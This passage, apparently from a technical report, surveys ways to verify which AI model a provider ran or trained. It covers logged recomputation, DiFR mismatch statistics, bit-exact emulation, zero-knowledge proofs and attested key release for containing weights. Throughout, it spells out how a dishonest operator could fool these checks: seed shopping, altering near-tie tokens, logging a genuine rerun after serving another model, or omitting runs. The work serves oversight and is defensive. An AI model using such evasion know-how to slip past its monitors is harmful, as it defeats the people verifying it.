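1. For every run, the prover logs the whole input, the output, the settings, the random seed and the hash of the model's weights. At the end of each day it combines the entries into a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root, which commits it to all of them.
2. The verifier picks entries at random.
3. The prover loads the weights and the chosen entries into a trusted cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
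4. The cluster runs the model on each input and compares the result with the logged output.
5. The cluster reports only which entries passed, so the verifier never sees the weights or the users' conversations.

Repeating a run is faster than the original, which has to produce its tokens one at a time. The cluster already has the finished answer, so it can process the request and answer together and compute in one pass which token the model would have chosen at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this is three to five times faster, and Rinberg and colleagues give a range of three to ten. This method also prevents one mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison, because the cluster predicts each token from the logged text rather than from its own earlier predictions.

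The trusted cluster can be small because it checks only a sample, though for a frontier model it would still need the few dozen chips required to run one copy. It must be at least as secure as the data centre because it holds the same weights. Each side also has reason to distrust a cluster the other supplied, since the prover's machine might pass every entry and the verifier's might leak the model. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides physically secure the cluster. Rinberg and colleagues propose a verification server with its own isolated hardware and software. Customers never wait for this server, so its designers can put security ahead of speed.

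Jin and colleagues' block-by-block checks don't need a jointly guarded cluster, but they run in trusted execution environments, so they again depend on chip security.

### Why honest reruns differ

Comparing the two outputs is not trivial because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, even though they always took the top-scoring token.

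The cause is the rounding described in the section on training, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. During inference, that order depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the software switches between calculation routines, called kernels, as the batch size changes. Each kernel splits up the sums differently, so the same request can produce slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

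The exact output also depends on the chip. Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total in a single step, while other generations group the products differently. Chips also look up functions such as exponentials in built-in tables that differ between designs.

These differences are tiny, so they usually change the choice of token only in a near-tie, when two tokens have almost the same score.

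### What a fixed seed does

Most services also add randomness on purpose, so that the model doesn't always choose the top-scoring token. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce them. If the verifier didn't have the seed, a dishonest prover could attribute almost any plausible answer to chance.

A common method, the Gumbel-Max trick, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Here is a toy example with three tokens:

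| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| fox | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The seed makes "dog" the only correct choice, although "cat" would be the most believable one without it. A rounding error of 0.01 is far too small to close the 0.3 gap between them.

The prover must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the request. Otherwise, it could try 1,000 seeds and pick the answer it liked best, and any of those answers would pass the check. One remedy is to calculate each seed from the request's number and a secret value that the prover committed to beforehand.

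### DiFR: measuring the mismatches

Karvonen and colleagues accept that honest reruns differ a little and measure whether the differences are too large. Their main method, Token-DiFR, gives each logged token the score

*s* = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *Tg*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*ₚ + *Tg*ₚ)

where *v* is the token the verifier gets, *p* is the token the prover logged, *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number from the seed and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much the randomness counts. In the toy example, with *T* = 1, logging "dog" scores 0, "cat" scores 0.3 and "fox" scores 1.6. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the average with those of runs known to be honest.

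The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts, which gave roughly a million tokens for each set-up. The honest runs used two types of chip, sometimes with the model split across four chips. The dishonest runs used the wrong seed, weights compressed to 4 bits, an 8-bit cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

The table gives results for the hardest case, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. A value of 1 means the method separates honest from dishonest batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The values cover only thresholds that would wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

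| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, includes thresholds that allow more false alarms. Even so, 1,000 tokens is only a page or two of text. The method needs that many because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original. Over 98 per cent of tokens match in honest runs, and often more than 95 per cent still match after a minor change.

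The change in temperature went undetected because it affected the scores less than switching between the two chips did. When the prover and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Detection therefore depends heavily on which runs the verifier accepts as honest. On the Qwen model, one popular inference program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, and the researchers left that program out of their main results. A verifier who had to accept the program would also have had to accept the 8-bit cache.

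A simpler test needs no seed and measures how unlikely the logged tokens are under the model, on average. It takes five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes, including quantization, and it is easy to evade. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of the compressed model until its average matched the original's, the test's detection fell almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

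Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing values from inside the model. The prover stores a short "fingerprint" of these values during the run, and the verifier recalculates it. This detects 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But a prover could have a prohibited model write the text, then pass the text through the declared model and store a genuine fingerprint. Doing so takes as much computation as honest inference, so the fingerprint check deters a company that wants to save money by serving a cheaper model, but not one that wants to hide which model it used. The seeded check on tokens is more important for catching that kind of deception.

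None of the dishonest runs used a different model or a fine-tuned version of the declared one. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed one. Fine-tuning that only removes safeguards is harder to judge, because it may barely change ordinary answers.

A high score isn't proof of fraud either. In November 2025, the researchers checked five companies that served Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a seed. Two companies' scores were consistent with the model they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest company could also evade this test by running the model as advertised only at temperature zero.

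### Watching for a long time

A verifier who checks answers every day for years will eventually raise a false alarm unless the method accounts for repeated checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this problem. In its tests on four models with up to 32 billion weights, 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed in honest reruns. That is enough to put at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of complete answers, so a rule that flagged every answer with a mismatch would be useless.

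Their monitor looks for answers with a mismatch too wide to be a near-tie and keeps a running total of the evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers contain such a mismatch. In a simplified version, the total starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 5.5 after an answer with a wide mismatch and by 0.5 after one without. For an honest prover, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. If the rate of wide mismatches rises to 40 per cent, the total typically passes 200 after about 20 answers. The real monitor combines seven such totals for different widths. After allowing for errors in estimating the honest rates, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is below 1 per cent.

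The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software stay the same as during calibration. The researchers designed the monitor to catch servers that hide stolen weights in their answers, and it did badly against attackers who knew the seed and changed only near-ties. A prover always knows its own seed, so it could change a few words in the same way, but a different model would also produce different words where there was no near-tie.

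*A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, is due at a workshop in December 2026. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say the method evens out the false-alarm rate between places where the model is sure of the next token and those where it is not. It also adds a test for single answers, with an error guarantee that covers a single check but not continuous monitoring.

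### Predicting the rounding exactly

The other approach is to reproduce the rounding itself. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, June 2026), Cankaya argues that most of the apparent noise in inference isn't random. Cankaya ran models from several families on two widely used inference programs, without switching on any special settings. Repeated runs under the same conditions matched to the last bit, even on chips in different companies' data centres. The number of other requests in the batch often affected the result, but their content never did.

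The exceptions were some kernels for compressed models. In these kernels, parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. One tested model, Kimi K2 Thinking, used such a kernel.

For everything else, the verifier can reproduce the result exactly if the prover records, in addition to the input and seed:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that ran;
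- how the operator split the model across chips;
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and recording it adds one whole number per step to the log. The prover can save a hash of one value from near the end of the calculation instead of all the intermediate results, because almost any earlier discrepancy would change that hash.

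The verifier could then repeat the run on the same type of chip. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step. For the A100, for example, it lines up the eight products and the running total in a 26-bit window and cuts off whatever falls outside. For exponentials, Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input into the real chip and saved the results in a 4-gigabyte table.

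The tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

| What the emulator calculated | Chips | Values that differed |
|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block, about half of a layer | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | None, with the exceptions below |
| One attention block, the other half | A100 | None of 71 million, on a text of 4,000 tokens |
| The whole model, 36 layers | A100 | None, on texts of 32 and 250 tokens |

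On the H100, 38 per cent of the values in one step differed for a 100-token text, because Nvidia's software used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover. On the L40, the emulator matched perfectly with one library of kernels, but the library that standard software uses gave different values in several tests.

Exact matching can reveal details that a statistical comparison misses. When Cankaya repeated runs on a different type of chip without the emulator, a change in the compression format produced a difference more than 20 times the hardware noise, but a change in batch size could not be detected. With exact matching, an operator who adds an undeclared ninth request to a batch of eight may leave a trace in the other eight answers. However, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than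 about 4,000 tokens.

### What exact checking costs

Cankaya estimates the cost of checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight and token, that is

2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

or about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computing behind OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Three large server processors at 60 per cent of their peak speed could do this much arithmetic in a day. Imitating the rounding probably makes it at least ten times slower, so the verifier would need 30 or more.

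The paper's heaviest case is a daily sample of 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens each. At the same 60 per cent of peak speed, recomputing it takes about 460 CPUs before the slowdown and 4,600 after it. The paper's figure of 275 is for full peak speed. The "tens to hundreds of CPUs" in its main text therefore holds only for the lighter samples, although a government could afford the heaviest one too.

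The larger obstacle is the emulator's limited coverage. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, though Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. The emulator works only for Nvidia chips, and the paper reports no tests on the Blackwell generation or anything newer. The tests also passed each text through the model all at once, as when a model reads a prompt, but writing an answer token by token involves different rounding. A large developer may also write its own kernels, and someone would have to study and imitate each one. For now, repeating the run on the same type of chip looks more practical than emulation.

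Another option is to make the prover's software less sensitive to the conditions it runs under. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues) notes that switching off batching would slow a service severely, and that kernels whose results don't depend on batch size add a fixed overhead. Cankaya cites a performance loss of about 20 per cent for one early set of such kernels, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own lose very little. *Vosti* (2026) reports that two leading inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes of this kind, less than a year after the idea appeared in a blog post.

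These modes would make a verifier's work much easier, because nobody would have to log the batch size. But they would also remove the trace that an undeclared request might leave. Cankaya suggests that rules could require kernels sensitive to whatever the verifier needs to know.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the logged outputs came from another model, and a check on such an output catches it with probability *d*. One random check then succeeds with probability *fd*, all *n* checks fail with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, and the chance of detecting the substitution is

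*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

For a 99 per cent chance of detection, the number of checks, *n*, has to be about 4.6/(*fd*), where *f* is the fraction of outputs that are false and *d* is the chance that a check catches a false output it examines. If one output in 1,000 is false and every check is reliable, the verifier needs about 4,600 checks. If each check catches only half of the false outputs it examines, the verifier needs 9,200. The size of the log hardly matters, so 4,600 checks work as well for a billion entries as for a million. The verifier can also spread the checks over time. At 460 a day, the chance of detection is 37 per cent after one day and 99 per cent after ten.

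The formula assumes that the verifier draws each output independently. Cankaya's paper gives a 96 per cent chance of detecting a prover who falsifies 0.1 per cent of records, but its 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64. If the prover falsified whole batches at a time, the chance of detection would be only 5 per cent. The verifier should therefore take each sequence from a different batch. This should require no more computation from the emulator, since the content of the other requests in a batch doesn't affect the result.

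The formula also leaves out false alarms, and these determine which of the two approaches suits each kind of cheating. Suppose a statistical test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest outputs. Among 4,600 checks, it would flag about 46 honest outputs and fewer than five false ones. Averaging the scores over all the outputs wouldn't help much. In the DiFR experiments with the Qwen model, 4-bit weights gave an average score of about 0.05, so using them for one output in 1,000 would raise the overall average by about 0.00005. That is much less than the change of about 0.02 caused by switching from one type of chip to the other.

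DiFR is therefore good at catching a prover who uses the wrong model for most of its work. To catch a prover who only occasionally uses it, the verifier needs exact matching, where a single mismatch is worth investigating, though it might have an innocent cause such as a wrongly logged batch size.

Very rare violations still take many checks to find. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of the logged answers come from a prohibited model, the verifier needs about 460,000 checks to have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. An H100 running at full speed without emulation would take about six days to do these checks, assuming sequences of the length in Cankaya's estimate. If only one answer in the log were false, the verifier would have to recompute 99 per cent of the log to have the same chance of finding it.

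### What a matching rerun leaves open

Recomputation works for a verifier with access to the prover's models and logs, but much less well for the public. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the full context or the seed. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of AI service security, covers only one defence that customers can run alone, which is to compare a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the genuine weights. With an average of ten answers per prompt, this caught a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time. If the weights are secret, customers can only compare the service's answers with its past ones, which may show that the model has changed but not which model is running.

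Some common ways of running models also need extra records. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, which speeds up the output. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a verifier could repeat this process if the prover logged which tokens came from the draft, but they have not tested the idea.

Even a perfect match proves only that the declared model would have produced the logged answer. The prover could send a customer an answer from a prohibited model, then run the same request through the declared model and log that second answer. To rule this out, the verifier needs an independent record of what left the data centre, perhaps from a device on the network cable or from customers who keep the answers they receive. A company that uses a model in-house may have no outside customers who could provide such a record.

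The prover can also leave a run out of the log. The verifier samples only declared outputs, so it could successfully repeat every one of them while a secret copy of M ran on other chips. Checking that the log is complete requires separately accounting for all the work the chips could have done.

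## Cryptographic proofs of inference and training

Recomputation requires a trusted cluster that holds the prover's weights and its users' conversations. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights can stay on the prover's own machines. The prover runs the model and produces a short proof that the answer follows from the weights it committed to. Anyone can check this proof on an ordinary computer, without having to trust the prover's chips. However, generating the proof takes far more computing than the original run.

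### Proving one matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. Suppose the secret table *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 5), and the input is *x* = (4, 6). The output is *y* = (1·4 + 2·6, 3·4 + 5·6) = (16, 42). The prover can show that this is correct without handing over the table, using a method called sumcheck:

1. The prover turns the weights into a polynomial, *W*(*r*, *s*) = 1 + 2*r* + *s* + *rs*. Setting *r* and *s* to 0 or 1 picks out a row and a column, so *W*(1, 1) = 5 is the weight in the second row and second column. The prover sends the verifier a commitment *C* to this polynomial.
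2. Both sides turn the input and output into polynomials in the same way: *x*(*s*) = 4 + 2*s* and *y*(*r*) = 16 + 26*r*. If the output is correct, *y*(*r*) = *W*(*r*, 0)·*x*(0) + *W*(*r*, 1)·*x*(1) for every value of *r*.
3. The verifier picks a random *r*, say 2, and calculates *y*(2) = 68. The prover replies with *g*(*s*) = 20 + 22*s* + 6*s*², which it claims is equal to *W*(2, *s*)·*x*(*s*). The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 20 + 48 = 68.
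4. The verifier picks a random *s*, say 3. Since *g*(3) = 140 and *x*(3) = 10, *W*(2, 3) has to be 14. The prover "opens" the commitment at this point, which means proving that the committed polynomial has the value 14 there.

If the prover falsely claims that the second output is 43, then *y*(2) is 70, and the prover needs a false *g* to pass step 3. A false *g* can agree with the true one at no more than two values of *s*. Many real systems choose *s* from about 10⁷⁷ values, so the false *g* will almost certainly fail step 4.

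The toy version leaks a little about the weights through *g* and the number 14. A zero-knowledge version hides such values behind random masks. The prover can derive the "random" choices from a hash of its earlier messages, which turns the conversation into a single file that anyone can check later. The method scales well for the verifier because each round halves the number of terms, so a row of 16,384 weights needs only 14 rounds.

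### What the proof states

To cover a whole model, the prover links many such checks, so that the output of each layer is the input of the next. *NanoZK* (2026) does this by publishing a hash of the values between layers, which lets separate machines prove all the layers at the same time. The complete proof establishes this relation:

there exist weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *C* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*

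The verifier knows *C*, *x* and *y* but not *W*. Some systems also keep the user's input *x* secret. The function *f* is the entire calculation, including the random seed and other settings that affect the answer. If *C* is the commitment in the registry entry for N, the fine-tuned model from the earlier ledger, the proof shows that N's weights give the answer *y* for the input *x*.

Proving the relation doesn't show that *W* is a good model or even a genuinely large one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised design and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof is still valid. A registry guards against this only if the evaluators tested the same weights that *C* commits to.

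### Why language models are expensive to prove

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication well, but a language model also uses exponentials, square roots and other non-linear functions. The usual solution is a lookup table. Both sides agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Proofs also require exact whole-number arithmetic. A system might store 0.37 as 37 and 1.42 as 142, multiply them to get 5,254, then divide by 100 and round to 53. Each rounding is another non-linear step to prove. The numbers in the proof are often about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits.

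This conversion complicates tracing because the proof describes a whole-number copy of the model, while most services run a version with ordinary rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, the two versions may choose differently, and the prover could not prove an honest answer. To avoid this, the service would have to run the whole-number copy, and the registry would need an entry for it.

Memory is also a limit, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. In tests by Xia and colleagues, proving a run of a model with only 270 million weights on 1,024 tokens used up to 260 gigabytes of main memory. The slowest part of the proof varied with the system and the length of the text, so they doubt that faster hardware for any one step would solve the problem.

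### The best systems so far

The table shows results from research papers, with most figures taken from the review by Xia and colleagues. A dash means that the works cited here give no figure. The GPT-2 systems ran on ordinary server processors and zkLLM ran on AI chips, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
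| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 per token | Under 200 kB | – |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | – | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per prompt, or about 0.68 per token | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | 0.34 seconds per token | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
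| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.70 seconds per token | 13 to 18 MB | 2.8 to 5.1 seconds |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | 0.30 seconds per token | – | – |

The 7-billion-weight figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the ZKTorch figure comes from Karvonen and colleagues.

Developers of the newest systems mostly tested them on GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Xia and colleagues tried DeepProve on a model with 7 billion weights, it failed in every configuration. They also timed zkLLM's code on one layer of a 7-billion-weight model. At that speed, a proof for a 2,048-token prompt would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice as long as zkLLM's developers reported for a model almost twice the size. The refactored code that Xia and colleagues used also didn't tie the proof to the weights, so someone could alter the weights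 and still pass. The fault is in the software, not the mathematics, but it would make the proofs useless to a registry.

Xia and colleagues also list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. That would be about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, but the only source is the company's blog.

Some older estimates of proving time are too high. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. The calculation assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for each token. But the prover can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment, and DeepProve and zkAgent prove a complete answer at once rather than token by token.

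The prover doesn't have to prove every answer. As with recomputation, a random sample from a committed log is enough. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token, and proving time grows in proportion from zkLLM's 0.39 seconds per token for 13 billion, each token would take about 3 seconds to prove. Checking 4,600 random answers would probably catch a prover who falsifies one in 1,000. At 1,000 tokens per answer, those proofs would take about 160 chip-days, which a large AI company could afford. But nobody has proved a run of such a large model, and doing so would need far more memory than a single chip has.

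### Proofs of training

A training step can be proved in the same way, but the proof must also cover the gradient calculation and the weight update. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes Kaizen, an early system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network.

Fine-tuning with adapters takes less computation to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents the first such proofs for large language models. In tests by Xia and colleagues, one step on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to verify. At that rate, a run of 300 steps would take about 27 hours to prove. Repeating a run of that length took less than half an hour in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

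*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the steps into one proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in 0.18 seconds. However, according to Xia and colleagues, it doesn't report the model's size.

These proofs can hide the weights and data, but they often reveal the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public verification program usually encodes this procedure, which may be a trade secret.

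In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer proves the finished model's score on a set of test texts instead of proving how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted. Such a proof could support the evaluation results in a registry entry, but it would reveal nothing about the model's parent or its training data.

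### A proposal for frontier training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), argue that developers could prove facts about much larger runs by checking random parts of the real calculation. The design resembles Shavit's training transcripts, but a proof takes the place of the trusted cluster:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. The design itself stays secret.
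2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. A device under the auditor's control separately hashes the traffic between servers, so the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random values from it. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats that part on its own chips and proves that the values match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

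The first proof shows that the commitments correspond to a real training step. Later proofs can include a running total of the computation used, so the developer cannot prove another step once the total passes an agreed limit.

The proof checks the chips' actual rounding, so it doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model. But it can't use the random-point check from the toy example, which requires exact arithmetic, so it samples 4,605 entries from the result of each matrix multiplication instead. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of detection is 37 per cent. That may be enough to enforce a limit on computing, since exceeding it would require a developer to cheat on a large scale. It's weaker evidence that no one has planted a backdoor, which could take only a few altered steps.

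Sampling also accounts for nearly all of the savings. For a model the size of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 1,024 chips could prove a sampled training step in seven hours, while proving every entry would take about 170 years. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

They estimate that training would cost 2 to 10 per cent more, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the increase comes from making the chips' results repeatable. The proofs would add about $326,000, but that pays for complete proofs of only ten of 100,000 steps, along with many smaller checks.

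The measured part of this estimate is small, and the figures for proving speed are assumptions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s, and making the results repeatable slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. This is far less than the fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B, whose results also had to match on different kinds of hardware. The test didn't split individual layers across chips, as frontier runs usually do, and the researchers say this could add another 6 to 10 per cent until someone writes better software.

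Nobody has yet produced a cryptographic proof of a full language model's gradient calculation that uses a chip's actual rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one their riskiest milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The network device also needs a reliable method, not yet developed, for matching traffic to the values in the model. The design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs across several data centres. Even an honest developer might fail a check, because hardware faults could silently corrupt hundreds of values in a run of this size.

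The paper therefore argues for a research programme, despite its title. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. One of the three researchers says in a funding request, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), that the most likely failure is that the secure protocols turn out to be too expensive and the affordable ones open to attack.

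### Proofs, attestation and recomputation compared

| | Attestation | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip's maker, the secrecy of its key and protection against tampering | The trusted cluster | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Computing cost | Low, but the chips need security features | Less than the original run for each output checked | Roughly 24 to 1,000 times the original run for each output proved |
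| What could leak | Little, unless someone breaks into the protected area | Weights and conversations, if the cluster is insecure | Usually the model's design, but not its weights |
| State of development | On sale, but impractical for the largest models | Prototypes | Prototypes, mostly for small models |

One kind of cryptographic check needs less computation but gives up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a version in which the prover commits to all the values in a run, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. Verification takes 12 milliseconds.

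FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Published results are still far from that. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively ranks checks on isolated computers first and proofs second, to be used if they mature. That order seems right for now. Proofs would be most valuable between rivals who can't agree on a cluster they both trust with the weights.

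### What a valid proof doesn't rule out

A valid proof, like a matching rerun, covers only one run, so it can't rule out a secret copy of M on other chips. Similarly, a developer could prove that a declared training run stayed below a limit on computing and still train a second model elsewhere.

A proof of inference also doesn't show where or when the run took place. The operator could answer a request in data centre B and produce the proof a month later in data centre A. A thief who had copied N's weights and the secret values behind its commitment could produce valid proofs that the verifier couldn't distinguish from the owner's.

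## Keeping copies of a model inside known data centres

Attestation, recomputation and proofs cannot detect a stolen copy that nobody presents for checking. To know where all the copies are, the verifier has to keep the weights from leaving the known sites, or notice when they leave.

### Few sites with narrow exits

Containing a model's weights starts with keeping them in as few places as possible, because every extra site adds staff, network links and backups. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that insecure backups may undermine the security of even a well-protected service.

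Model weights are easier to protect because they are large, while a service that sends only text needs very little outbound capacity. Ten billion tokens a day, at roughly 4 bytes each, come to 40 gigabytes. If inspectors capped the site's outbound traffic at that amount, a thief who replaced every answer with raw weights would need 25 days to steal a 1-terabyte model, and customers would notice the missing answers on the first day. A site that also sends out images or training data needs more outbound capacity, so it makes sense to do that work on machines that hold no weights.

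Access controls limit what people inside the site can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of Amazon's Nitro System, designed to keep Amazon's own staff out of customers' running machines. A third party has reviewed the design. In most cloud services, staff can still use administrative tools to duplicate a machine or rewrite its security policy, so the site has to restrict those tools too.

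The usual yardstick for such defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, which ranks them by the attackers they could stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarise its five levels:

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
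| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two levels where available. RAND's conditions are that the trusted execution environment (TEE) withstands physical attack, that the key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside it, and that the code running there is audited and signed. The TEE.fail researchers showed that current server processors don't meet the condition on physical attack.

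### When the operator may be the thief

The RAND levels are meant for a developer that wants to stop its weights from getting out. At SL3, for example, an insider is a disloyal employee. Under an agreement between states, the developer itself may want a secret copy, and the whole organisation may be working against the verifier. The developer employs the guards, holds the administrators' passwords and can take a server apart unobserved. The country's government can also order the staff to help and to keep quiet about it.

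In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that security against such insiders was one to five years away, or between late 2025 and late 2029. The early end of that range has passed, and the TEE.fail attack of October 2025 makes the later end look more realistic.

The operator could also make its copy before containment begins, because training normally leaves unencrypted weights on the developer's storage. For models that need SL4 or SL5 security, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer either harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights once an encrypted version is ready, or train the model inside a TEE, so that even the owner never has direct access to the weights. Destroying the weights would not satisfy a suspicious verifier, because the developer could have copied them first. Training inside a TEE would be much better evidence that no copy exists,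 but it would have to work across thousands of chips, and confidential computing on AI chips began with single chips.

### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

Encrypted weights can sit on ordinary storage as long as the key goes only to machines that will protect it. The machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, because methods for calculating on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the white paper describe much the same procedure:

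1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and builds the software that will run them. It also writes a policy that states which software, firmware and chip settings are acceptable, then gives the key and the policy to a key service.
2. The operator starts the approved software in a protected virtual machine, with the AI chip in its confidential mode.
3. A checking service asks the machine for a fresh attestation, which covers both the processor and the AI chip. It also contains a temporary public key that the machine has just created.
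4. The checking service compares the attestation with the policy. It refuses if the firmware or software is not the approved version, if someone has switched off a security feature, or if a certificate is no longer valid.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected machine can decrypt it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

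The weights file can be part of the software image, be kept on separate storage or be sent over the network after start-up. In each case, the host computer never has the weights in readable form, according to Nvidia's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*.

This procedure would also help a verifier count copies. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* calls for an audit record of key releases that leaves out prompts, answers and weights. Since a machine can't open the model without the key, the record would list every machine that has opened it. This record would be close to the inventory of running copies in Scher and Thiergart's first condition. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, so that an unexpected request gets no reply.

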